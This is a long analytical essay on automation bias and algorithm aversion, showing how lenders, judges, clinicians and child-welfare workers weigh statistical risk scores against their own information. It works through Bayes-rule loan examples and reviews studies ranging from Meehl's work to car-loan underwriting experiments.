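# Automation bias and the weighing of predictive scores against expert judgement in lending and investment

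## What a risk score says and how to combine it with other knowledge

Lenders and investors increasingly make decisions after seeing a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will default, a firm will fail or an asset will reach a certain price. The model is fitted to past cases, and the person reading its estimate often has information that it lacks. That person has to decide how far the extra information should change the decision. Some people follow the estimate even when available evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Others discount a model that predicts better than they do, which is called algorithm aversion.

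Suppose a lender reviewing a small firm's loan application sees a predicted 15% chance of default. The lender also knows that the firm signed a large supply contract last week, which is not yet in any database. Whether the contract should change the decision depends partly on what the lender stands to gain and lose, and partly on what the 15% refers to.

### What the number refers to

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely an outcome is, given the recorded traits of a case. The 15% therefore describes the group of firms that resemble the applicant in age, industry, payment history and the model's other inputs. If the estimate is sound, about 15 of every 100 such firms default, but a lender can't tell from the score alone whether this applicant will be one of them.

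A model that defined the group differently would give a different number. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying in the coming year. They start from the death rate for white men aged 75. His damaged heart valve raises the figure, his daily five-mile walk and having quit smoking lower it, and his thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own group, which statisticians call the reference class. Narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases to count, since ten yes-or-no traits already make 1,024 groups. A lender who learns of a contract is in effect moving the firm into a narrower class for which nobody has counted the defaults.

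Users of a score need to know exactly which outcome it predicts, as well as which group it is based on. Dun & Bradstreet, an American company that collects data on businesses, has a widely sold Failure Score. According to its *D&B Failure Score*, the score predicts the likelihood that a business will seek legal relief from its creditors, or close without paying them in full, within twelve months. A business that closes because its owner retires, with every bill paid, is not a failure by this definition, but it would count in the company's Viability Rating, which includes voluntary closures and dormant firms. Equifax's *Why Choose Business Failure Risk Score?* describes a rival score that predicts whether a company will cease operations. None of these outcomes is the same as default on a particular loan, because a firm can miss its payments to one bank and keep trading.

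Dun & Bradstreet supplies the Failure Score as a number from 1,001 to 1,875, a percentile from 1 to 100 and a class from 1 to 5. A low number or percentile means high risk, but class 1 is the safest. Dun & Bradstreet's *Quick Reference Guide* to its British and Irish scores calls the Failure Score "a relative measure of risk" that compares an organisation with others in the same country. None of the three forms gives the probability that a firm will fail. If a recession doubled every firm's chance of failing, a firm at the 40th percentile could stay there.

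A lender who wants to weigh gains against losses needs calibrated rates, meaning that predicted rates match actual ones. For example, about 15% of the cases scored at 15% should default. Dun & Bradstreet's *D&B Viability Rating Quick Guide* sorts firms into nine bands and projects that 0.2% of those in band 1 will be out of business within a year, 13% of those in band 6 and 65% of those in band 9. A supplier can check these rates against its own customers. If it has 1,000 customers in band 6, about 130 should go out of business within a year. If 250 do, the rating is badly calibrated for those customers, even if it still ranks them correctly against customers in bands 5 and 7.

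A company's chance of failing depends on the base rate, the frequency of failure among firms in general, as well as on how the score ranks it. Chih (2026), in *Updated US Failure Score v8 for US Companies*, an article for the data company Altares, reports that the 10% of companies with the lowest scores in the newest version contain 72% of the failures. If 100 firms in 10,000 fail in a year, 72 of those failures are among the 1,000 lowest-scored firms, so a firm in that group has a 7.2% chance of failing. It is easy to ignore the base rate and mistake the 72% for that chance. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that much over-reliance on decision aids comes from this kind of error, in which people mistake the reliability of the system for the probability of the outcome.

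An assessment, in the narrower sense, is a judgement about one particular borrower or firm. It may use a score, but it also weighs facts that are not in the model. Dun & Bradstreet's *Portugal Failure Score* uses the word more broadly, describing the product itself as an "overall statistical assessment". Models use hard information, which is recorded as numbers or categories, such as income or payment history. People close to a borrower may also have soft information, which is hard to record in a standard form, such as the owner's reputation or the reason for one bad month. Soft information held by people close to a firm or its market is often called local knowledge. The signed contract in the example falls between hard and soft information, because it would be easy to record but nobody has yet done so.

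### Following the score and discounting it

*Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review written with credit scoring in mind, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a loan officer approves a firm because it scored well, even though the accounts in front of the officer have been doctored. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a monitoring system raises no alert and an officer leaves a credit line open after the borrower's main customer has gone bankrupt.

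Research on automation bias began in aviation, with pilots who trusted flight systems over their own instruments and senses. Gsenger and Strle report three explanations from that literature. People use the output as a short cut to save effort, they believe the machine is better at analysis than they are, and they work less hard when they share a task, whether with a machine or a colleague. The last explanation applies quite strongly to a lender whose file will show that the system recommended the decision. Gsenger and Strle also note that child welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania tended to move their own risk estimates towards the model's.

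Accuracy is only part of what persuades people to rely on a system. In an experiment that the same review describes, participants earned $5 for each maze they solved within a minute and could pay $2 for an algorithm's help. One group heard that the algorithm was 75% accurate, a second that 54% of people used it, a third that 70% did, and a fourth heard nothing. Telling participants that other people used the algorithm was the most effective way to persuade them to use it. A lender in an office where everyone follows the score is under similar pressure, however accurate the score has been.

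Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite loss. A lender who discounts a good model turns away sound borrowers and accepts bad ones that the model would have caught. It is harder than the definitions suggest to tell which tendency a given lender has. Researchers usually measure over-reliance by how often people accept incorrect suggestions, which works when events soon show whether a suggestion was right. But neither a default nor a repayment refutes an estimate that one firm has a 15% chance of default. Mikhaylova and colleagues conclude that where correctness shows only over a long series of cases, it makes more sense to examine the reasoning behind the decision.

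They also reject the rule that people should follow a system about as often as it is right, for instance in 80% of cases if it is 80% accurate. A person could follow the system in 80% of cases and still depart from it in the wrong 20%. The person has to be able to pick out the cases that call for an override, a decision that departs from what the model or its cut-off recommends. Psychologists debated that ability for decades before credit scores appeared on lenders' screens.

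### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

In 1954 Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with a formula on the same cases. He called it clinical prediction when a person thinks the evidence over and reaches a conclusion, and statistical prediction when a fixed rule combines the evidence. In every study the formula did as well as the experts or better. In one of the studies, by Theodore Sarbin in 1943, college counsellors were in a similar position to lenders. They predicted incoming students' grades using each student's aptitude score, school record, further test scores, a long personal form and an interview. An equation using only the aptitude score and school record matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

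Grove later led a much larger review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with the bankruptcy of firms among the outcomes. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the two were roughly even in the other 64. A method counted as clearly more accurate if its lead was at least about as large as the difference between 60% and 50% of predictions correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information in the formula and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full version of the review, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

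Meehl saw from the start that an equation can leave out a decisive fact, and his example of this objection became the standard one. A sociologist's equation gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stand by the 84%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many different rare facts, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

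Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it justifies most of the overrides that experts make. Suppose an expert and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 800. Any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 200, where exactly one of them is right. If the expert were right in more than 100 of those, the expert would be more accurate overall. Grove and Meehl argue that since this almost never happens, experts' departures from the formula must be wrong at least as often as right.

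That conclusion groups all the disagreements together, but Grove and Meehl concede that there are two kinds. In some, the expert has a new fact. In others, perhaps most, the expert is only reweighting facts already in the formula, and doing so inconsistently from case to case. Suppose 40 of the 200 disagreements rest on new facts and the expert is right in 30 of them, while the other 160 are reweightings and the expert is right in 60. The expert is then right in 90 of the 200 and loses to the formula. But an expert who departed from the formula only in the 40 new-fact cases would make 20 more correct predictions per 1,000 than the formula. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds, and they advised overriding the formula only in clear broken-leg cases.

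These studies bear on lending less directly than their totals might suggest. They compared a person's prediction with a formula's, and a person who never saw the formula could not have overridden it. A lender who sees the score can combine it with their own judgement, which could work better than either method alone or could add automation bias to the lender's other errors. The studies also counted correct predictions, which treats all errors alike, but approving a loan that defaults and rejecting one that would have been repaid seldom cost a lender the same amount.

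### The loan worked through

Suppose that the loan in the example brings a gain of 8 if the firm repays and a loss of 60 if it defaults, per 100 lent. With *p* for the chance of default, the expected result is

(1 − *p*) × 8 − *p* × 60.

The expected result is zero when *p* = 8 / (8 + 60), or 11.8%. In general, this break-even default probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. At 15% the expected result is 6.8 − 9.0, a loss of 2.2, so on the score alone the lender should refuse the loan.

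The lender's own terms, not the model, determine the cut-off. A lender with better collateral, who would lose only 40 on a default, breaks even at a default probability of 8/48, or 16.7%, and should accept the same firm on the same score. Because lending to a firm that defaults costs much more than refusing one that would have repaid, an override has to meet a high standard. At the original terms, loans made against the score make money only if more than 88% of them are repaid.

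The lender can now adjust the score for the contract. This example assumes that the model's inputs don't reflect the contract, even indirectly, and that among firms scored at 15%, such contracts are half as common among those that default as among those that repay. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest to apply to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of default start at 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The lender multiplies them by one half to get 0.088, which converts back to a probability of 0.088/1.088, or 8.1%. The expected result is now a gain of about 2.5, so the loan is worth making.

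Counting firms gives the same answer. In this example, 1,000 firms are scored at 15%, and 40% of those that repay and 20% of those that default have this kind of contract.

| | Default | Repay | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a contract | 30 | 340 | 8.1% |
| Without a contract | 120 | 510 | 19.0% |
| All firms | 150 | 850 | 15.0% |

The score of 15% is the correct default rate for all 1,000 firms together, and the contract divides them into a safer and a riskier group. When an applicant says it has no contract, the lender should raise the estimate to 19%, as the middle row shows. This adjustment is easy to overlook. A lender who lowers the estimate for firms with a contract but leaves it at 15% for the rest will expect about 125 defaults among the 1,000 firms and see 150.

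Mikhaylova and colleagues apply the same rule in the opposite order. Their user first forms an estimate, then revises it using the system's suggestion as evidence. The order doesn't change the result as long as each piece of information is counted once.

### When the contract should change nothing

Suppose instead that the contract is already in the model's data. The 15% is then the default rate for firms with such a contract and the applicant's other traits. Halving the odds because of the contract would count it twice. The lender would estimate the default risk at 8.1% and expect to gain 2.5, but would lose 2.2 on the average loan of this kind.

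Few lenders would double-count a fact they could see listed among the model's inputs. They are more likely to double-count facts that the model includes in another form. Dun & Bradstreet's listed inputs for the Failure Score include a firm's age and company type, its net worth, its record of payments to suppliers and any lawsuits or liens against it. A lender might see a poor score and object that the firm has traded for twenty years and always paid its suppliers. That lender has no new information, because the score already includes both facts.

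The contract could be partly reflected in the data in the same way. Firms that win large contracts may also tend to pay on time and have a higher net worth, both of which the model uses. Across the whole market, contracts could then be half as common among firms that default as among firms that repay, while the difference is much smaller among firms with the same score, which is the comparison the calculation needs. For the loan to break even, contracts must be no more than about 76% as common among the defaulting firms as among the repaying ones. If they are 90% as common, the chance of default is 13.7%, and a lender who assumed they were half as common makes a loan with an expected loss of 1.3.

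A new version of a model also changes what counts as new information. Dun & Bradstreet gives 30 October 2026 as the release date for the eighth version of its American Failure Score and estimates that about 70% of scored businesses will move to a different risk class. It adds that a change does not necessarily mean anything bad has happened to the business. Chih lists merchant transactions, business registrations and detailed filings on secured loans among the data in the new version. A supplier who knew from a customer's card takings that trade was picking up may have had good reason to depart from the old score, but adjusting the new score for the same observation could count it twice.

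The lender can also be wrong about the fact itself. Suppose the lender has not seen the contract and has only the owner's word for it. In the table above, 510 repaying firms and 120 defaulting firms have no contract. If a fifth of those repaying firms and two-fifths of those defaulting firms claim to have one anyway, 520 firms in all report a contract and 78 of them default. That is exactly 15%, the same rate as for all the firms in the table, so the owner's word should not change the lender's estimate, even though a real contract would lower it substantially.

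Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg is strong evidence because two things are nearly certain: anyone can see the hip cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts stay at home. The lender starts without either kind of certainty about the contract, but can become nearly certain that it exists by reading the document and telephoning the customer who signed it. The lender would also need records of past loans to know how much less often firms with such contracts default than others with the same score. Without those records, the one half in the calculation is a guess.

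## Child-welfare workers who were shown wrong risk scores

Loan records seldom reveal whether lenders follow wrong risk scores, because a single default does not show that a score was wrong. This is easier to study when a known fault has altered a score and someone can later calculate the correct one. Such a fault affected a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2016. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the hotline workers' decisions with the scores they were shown and with the correct scores.

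### The screening decision and the tool

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or to screen it out. The worker knows what the caller said and can open the county's records on the children and adults involved, including criminal history and past contact with child welfare. These records contain hundreds of items, too many to weigh systematically on every call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into one number.

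The tool uses two statistical models fitted to reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other the chance that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases. The score is a ranking, like Dun & Bradstreet's percentile, rather than a probability. Workers see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report.

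If any child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still screen the report out, but only with a supervisor's approval. A lender would restrict overrides in the same way if it required a manager's signature for every loan below its cut-off.

### What the workers did with wrong scores

The errors came from the database queries that supplied the models. Some queries returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with a recorded history could be scored as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but others were far off, and some reports gained or lost the mandatory label by mistake.

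De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores afterwards. Their data run from January 2015, before the tool was in use, to December 2017. They excluded reports with no score, reports the county must investigate by law, and reports on families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

| Reports | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool | about 45% |
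| Correct score at the mandatory level, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score at the mandatory level, after the tool | 71% |
| Shown with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Shown with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

The overall share of families investigated stayed the same, probably because the agency investigates as many as its staff can handle. But workers did take the tool into account. Once they had it, they investigated more families with the highest correct scores and fewer with low or moderate ones.

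The workers also did not follow the label blindly. If they had relied on it alone, they would have screened in correctly and wrongly labelled reports at the same rate. They screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled reports and 66% of all labelled reports. Since the 66% includes the wrongly labelled ones, the rate for correctly labelled reports must have been somewhat higher. Even so, workers sent investigators to more than half of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those families had high scores anyway, and nobody knows how many the workers would have investigated without the label, so these figures leave room for some automation bias.

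Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range.

The workers were well placed to spot a bad score. The fault affected the inputs to the models but not the records, so a worker who opened a family's file saw the correct history. They also had the caller's account, which the models did not use, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool showed them no reasons for its score and no list of inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers given such a list might have noticed the zeros, or might have trusted the list and stopped opening the files.

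### What the Allegheny data cannot establish

The corrected score is what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so a worker who agrees with it may still be wrong about the child. The social workers' later decisions provide a partial check, because after each visit they decide whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15% of the others. The share of all investigated reports that led to a new case also rose, from 18% before the tool to 21% after it. Neither comparison includes the families that workers screened out.

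The fault was also not random, because it changed the scores of families with particular kinds of records, who may have differed from other families in ways that were obvious on the telephone. A worker who noticed that a score looked wrong would have made the same decision as one who ignored it, so the data cannot show whether workers detected the errors or simply disregarded the tool.

Among families whose correct score was at the mandatory level, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. This is difficult to reconcile with the rise in that share from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. It is not obvious how seeing a high score increased investigations if seeing a low one did not reduce them.

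The recalculation may be part of the explanation because it used later records. By then the county could have learned more about the adults in a family, for instance that it had first listed the wrong person as the perpetrator. If investigations produced some of that information, a higher "correct" score could have resulted from a worker's decision to screen the family in. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention these later changes but think they affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

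### Students in a flight simulator

The experiments that made automation bias a research subject included a control condition, which the Allegheny data lack. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka's team told them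 that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a false instruction on six others, such as reporting that a normal gauge was in the red.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
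| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses where the aid was right, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row shows errors of omission and the second shows errors of commission. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six false instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them. Yet students with the aid thought, on average, that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

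Students with the aid did better over the whole task, as the last row shows. The summary of the 1999 article says that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it did not. If the students had behaved in the same way with a worse aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100. A lender deciding whether to use a scoring model likewise has to weigh the errors that automation bias causes against the model's benefits.

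Several differences may explain why the students followed 65% of false instructions while call workers resisted many wrong scores. The students had seconds to respond while also operating a joystick, whereas a call worker considers one family at a time. The aid also told the students exactly which button to press, so they could follow it without thinking, but a call worker who sees a score of 14 still has to decide what to do. The call workers were also trained staff dealing with real children, while the students were taking part for course credit.

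Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine in response to the message, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

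### Judges and admissions officers

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve accuracy where people were better than the system and reduce it where the system was better. The average does not show whether people accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, since either error can make the combination fall short.

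American judges often see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or how long a sentence to impose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and conclude that these scores have had modest effects at most. Their strongest evidence is the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the recommendation of a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomly chosen share of the cases, and followed it 70% of the time. Their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly between cases with the recommendation and cases without it.

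Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in this literature. They note that the influence of risk scores on sentencing in Virginia fell over time, although one might expect habit to increase it. This is reasonable evidence that judges do not defer to the scores wholesale, but frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias in individual cases. The judges who followed 70% of recommendations could have agreed with most of them anyway, and good and bad overrides could have cancelled out in the average. Almost all of the research is American, and it covers only a few tools.

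In one study from the review, Angelova and colleagues examined who benefits from overriding an algorithm by comparing 62 judges with its recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants whose case files recorded aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will offend or fail to appear. Both groups used facts beyond the score, but only the more successful judges used predictive ones. The sample is small, though the difference fits Grove and Meehl's advice to keep overrides for facts that are both new and informative.

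*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, at a selective American university, of whether seeing a score changes a decision. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well. Each model placed applicants in ten bands, and the two disagreed about 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, in many cases by two bands or more. The researchers randomly chose which model's band the admissions officers saw for each applicant. Showing the higher band raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

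The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower band. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether officers ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and no applicant passed or failed on it alone, unlike in a lending system that declines everyone below a cut-off.

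### Pathologists and radiologists

Judges and admissions officers weigh aims other than accuracy, such as just punishment or a balanced class, which makes their errors hard to count. Questions about medical images come closer to having a right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate beside each one. The estimates were accurate for roughly half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

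Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, the expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI estimate also lay. In 29 others, the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, and the AI estimate was also on the correct side. By this count the system did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates were closer on average to the true percentage when they used it, because small improvements on many images outweighed the cases in which they crossed the threshold the wrong way.

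The denominator of the 7% includes images on which the AI system was right and images on which the expert was wrong from the start. Neither could produce this kind of error, so the rate must have been higher among the remaining images. However, experts who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer, so some of the 38 may have changed their minds without the system's influence.

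Radiologists reading chest X-rays made the opposite mistake on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists under four conditions. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an algorithm's probability for each possible disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm had. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

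The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their average performance improved when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the algorithm's predictions. This supports keeping a person with extra information in the decision, but also shows that such a person may gain nothing from a good model.

The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the algorithm's predictions, so they had not disregarded it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks that disease is likely. The algorithm used the same image, so its high probability may largely reflect the same shadow. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes too certain. Lenders double-count in the same way when they adjust a score for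 something the model already includes.

The second mistake, treating overlapping evidence as independent, does more to explain the lack of improvement. In the researchers' model, it can make a decision worse than having no prediction at all, while giving good predictions too little weight only reduces their benefit. In the experiment, predictions helped when the algorithm was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the algorithm was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the algorithm alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. An algorithm newer than the 2019 one they used might shift more cases to the machine, but the radiologists' errors in combining evidence do not depend on the algorithm's age.

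### When people rely too much and when too little

Workload is the most familiar explanation for over-reliance, and the evidence partly supports it. The pathologists judged half of the images under a ten-second limit. They crossed the threshold wrongly 19 times in 280 both with and without the limit. But under the limit they gave the AI estimate more weight, and when they wrongly followed it across the threshold, their average error was 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive. If it is real, time pressure makes people's mistakes larger before it makes them more frequent.

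Independent information helps only if people look at it. The students could check the aid at a glance against perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every instruction, displayed the word "Verify" beside the instructions for some, and gave some a partner to help monitor the screen. None of these measures reduced errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce the average number of false instructions they followed, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Call workers, in contrast, had to take in the caller's account to do their job. A loan officer who must read the accounts before deciding is in a similar position to the call workers, while one who opens the file only when the score looks odd is closer to the students.

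Some outputs are also easier to check than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with an answer that people could in principle know, such as whether an engine is on fire. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where even a good model is often wrong and no instrument can show the right answer in advance. A loan involves both kinds of task. The officer can check the income figure in the model against a bank statement, but nothing in the file can confirm or refute a 15% chance of default. The same officer could therefore trust the model's inputs too much and its estimate too little.

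Experience and a sense of responsibility seem to reduce over-reliance, although the evidence is weaker. Pathologists with more years of practice gave the AI estimate less weight. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But performance did not change significantly when the researchers made some pilots more accountable, so pilots who are already careful may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Alberdi (2009) adds that trust in an alerting system is not the only reason people can miss a problem it fails to flag, and that training does not address all the reasons.

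The Allegheny workers had all of these advantages except an answer they could look up. They had also learned to judge reports from the records before any score existed, an advantage that will not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired after the tool arrived would catch its errors as well.

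## Car loans and consumer loans decided by machines and by people

The strongest evidence that a lender should follow its model comes from an American company that buys car loans. For more than six years, the company randomly assigned each loan application to an employee or an automated system. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the profit, default rate and pricing of the two groups of loans.

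### The experiment at the car lender

The company does not deal with car buyers directly. A buyer agrees a price with a dealer and fills in a credit application, which the dealer sends to several lenders at once. Interested lenders bid, and the dealer takes the bid that earns the dealership the most and that the buyer will accept. The winning lender then buys the loan and collects the payments. The borrowers are subprime, meaning they have poor credit records. They pay about 19% interest on average, and more than a fifth of them default.

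Underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms, look at an applicant's credit score, income, job history and past bankruptcies, and at the car's resale value. The company's guidelines sort applicants into risk tiers with an interest rate for each, but underwriters have some discretion over the rate and over how far below face value to buy the loan. The automated system instead puts the risk factors into an equation, with weights from an ordinary regression on default. According to an early draft of the paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), underwriters also had information that the equation lacked, because dealers sometimes told them more about a borrower to help the application succeed.

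From 2013 every application had an equal chance of going to the system or to an underwriter. About 2 million applications led to some 140,000 loans, split roughly evenly between the two. The underwriters did not see the system's estimates, so the experiment shows the effect of replacing people with a model, not whether people over-rely on one. It resembles the comparisons Meehl reviewed in that respect, but it measures success by profit instead of the number of correct predictions.

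| | Underwriters' loans | Automated system's loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the amount invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |

For every $10,000 invested, the system's loans earned about $270 more than the underwriters' loans. In relative terms, its profit was 10.2% higher and its default rate 6.8% lower. Many of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their remaining payments. The result does not depend on those estimates, because the system also led by 2.5 percentage points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

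The higher interest rates can explain only part of the difference. If the system had just charged the same borrowers more, its loans would have defaulted at least as often as the underwriters' loans. When Jansen and colleagues compared loans with similar credit scores, debts, cars and dealers, the system's loans still defaulted 2.1 percentage points less often.

The auction may be part of the reason. If an underwriter overestimates risk as often as they underestimate it, the lender tends to lose the auction when the rate is too high and win when it is too low, so it ends up with many loans whose risk was underestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. Because of it, inconsistent judgement costs a lender more in this market than in one where each borrower approaches a single bank.

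The comparison covers only applications that became loans. In a 2021 discussion of the paper, the economist Sasha Indarte points out that the best check on the random assignment would compare all applicants, including those the lender rejected. The similar number of loans on each side is reassuring, but the system and the underwriters could still have approved different kinds of people.

### Commissions and complicated applications

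Jansen and colleagues propose two explanations for the underwriters' weaker results. The first is that underwriters had a reason to charge too little. Indarte reports that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A lower interest rate made a bid more likely to win and earn the underwriter that payment, while the lender bore most of the loss from a bad loan.

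The lender's rule about loan size made this conflict visible. A loan to a high-risk borrower for more than 125% of the car's value required an exception and a higher interest rate. On a car worth $13,800, about the average in the data, the limit was $17,250. An underwriter could offer a high-risk borrower a competitive rate on a loan just below the limit without breaking the rule.

Underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below the 125% limit, and these borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies than others near the limit. Jansen and colleagues found that these loans were 6.5 percentage points more likely to default within three years than the underwriters' other loans near the limit. The automated system's loans showed no such increase. The system's profit advantage over the underwriters was 7.5 percentage points just below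 the limit and 2.3 points on other loans nearby.

Someone could also have overstated a car's value to bring a loan below 125%. To check this, Jansen and colleagues estimated each car's value from its make, model, age, mileage and warranty. They found no sign that people had inflated the values of cars with loans just below the limit.

The second explanation is that underwriters struggled to combine many facts at once. Jansen and colleagues used more than 15 years of earlier loans to identify the kinds of application for which default was hardest to predict, and called these more complex. The system's lead over the underwriters grew with complexity. Once the researchers took complexity into account, a higher predicted chance of default did not increase the lead further. The underwriters therefore seem to have struggled with applications that were hard to assess, which were not always the riskiest.

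When Jansen and colleagues divided borrowers into nine groups by credit score and debt relative to income, the system earned more than people did in every group. Its lead was 5.3 percentage points for borrowers with low scores and high debts, and 2.6 points for those with high scores and low debts. The summary of the 2025 paper somewhat understates this advantage when it says that people and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

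Underwriters' interest rates were slightly further than the system's from what the recorded facts about a loan would predict. The underwriters may have treated similar borrowers differently, as Grove and Meehl would expect, or they may have used information from dealers, who are not impartial because they want to sell cars. If they did use dealers' information, it did not help enough to make up for their other mistakes.

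Indarte doubts that the evidence separates the two explanations. Complex applications may give underwriters more room to bend the rules, so their pay could also explain the larger gap on those loans. She suggests checking whether loans clustered just below the 125% limit more often when the application was complex. The distinction matters to a lender choosing a remedy, because better pay rules might fix a problem caused by pay but would do little for underwriters who cannot weigh dozens of facts consistently.

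### How Chinese loan officers used accounts and telephone calls

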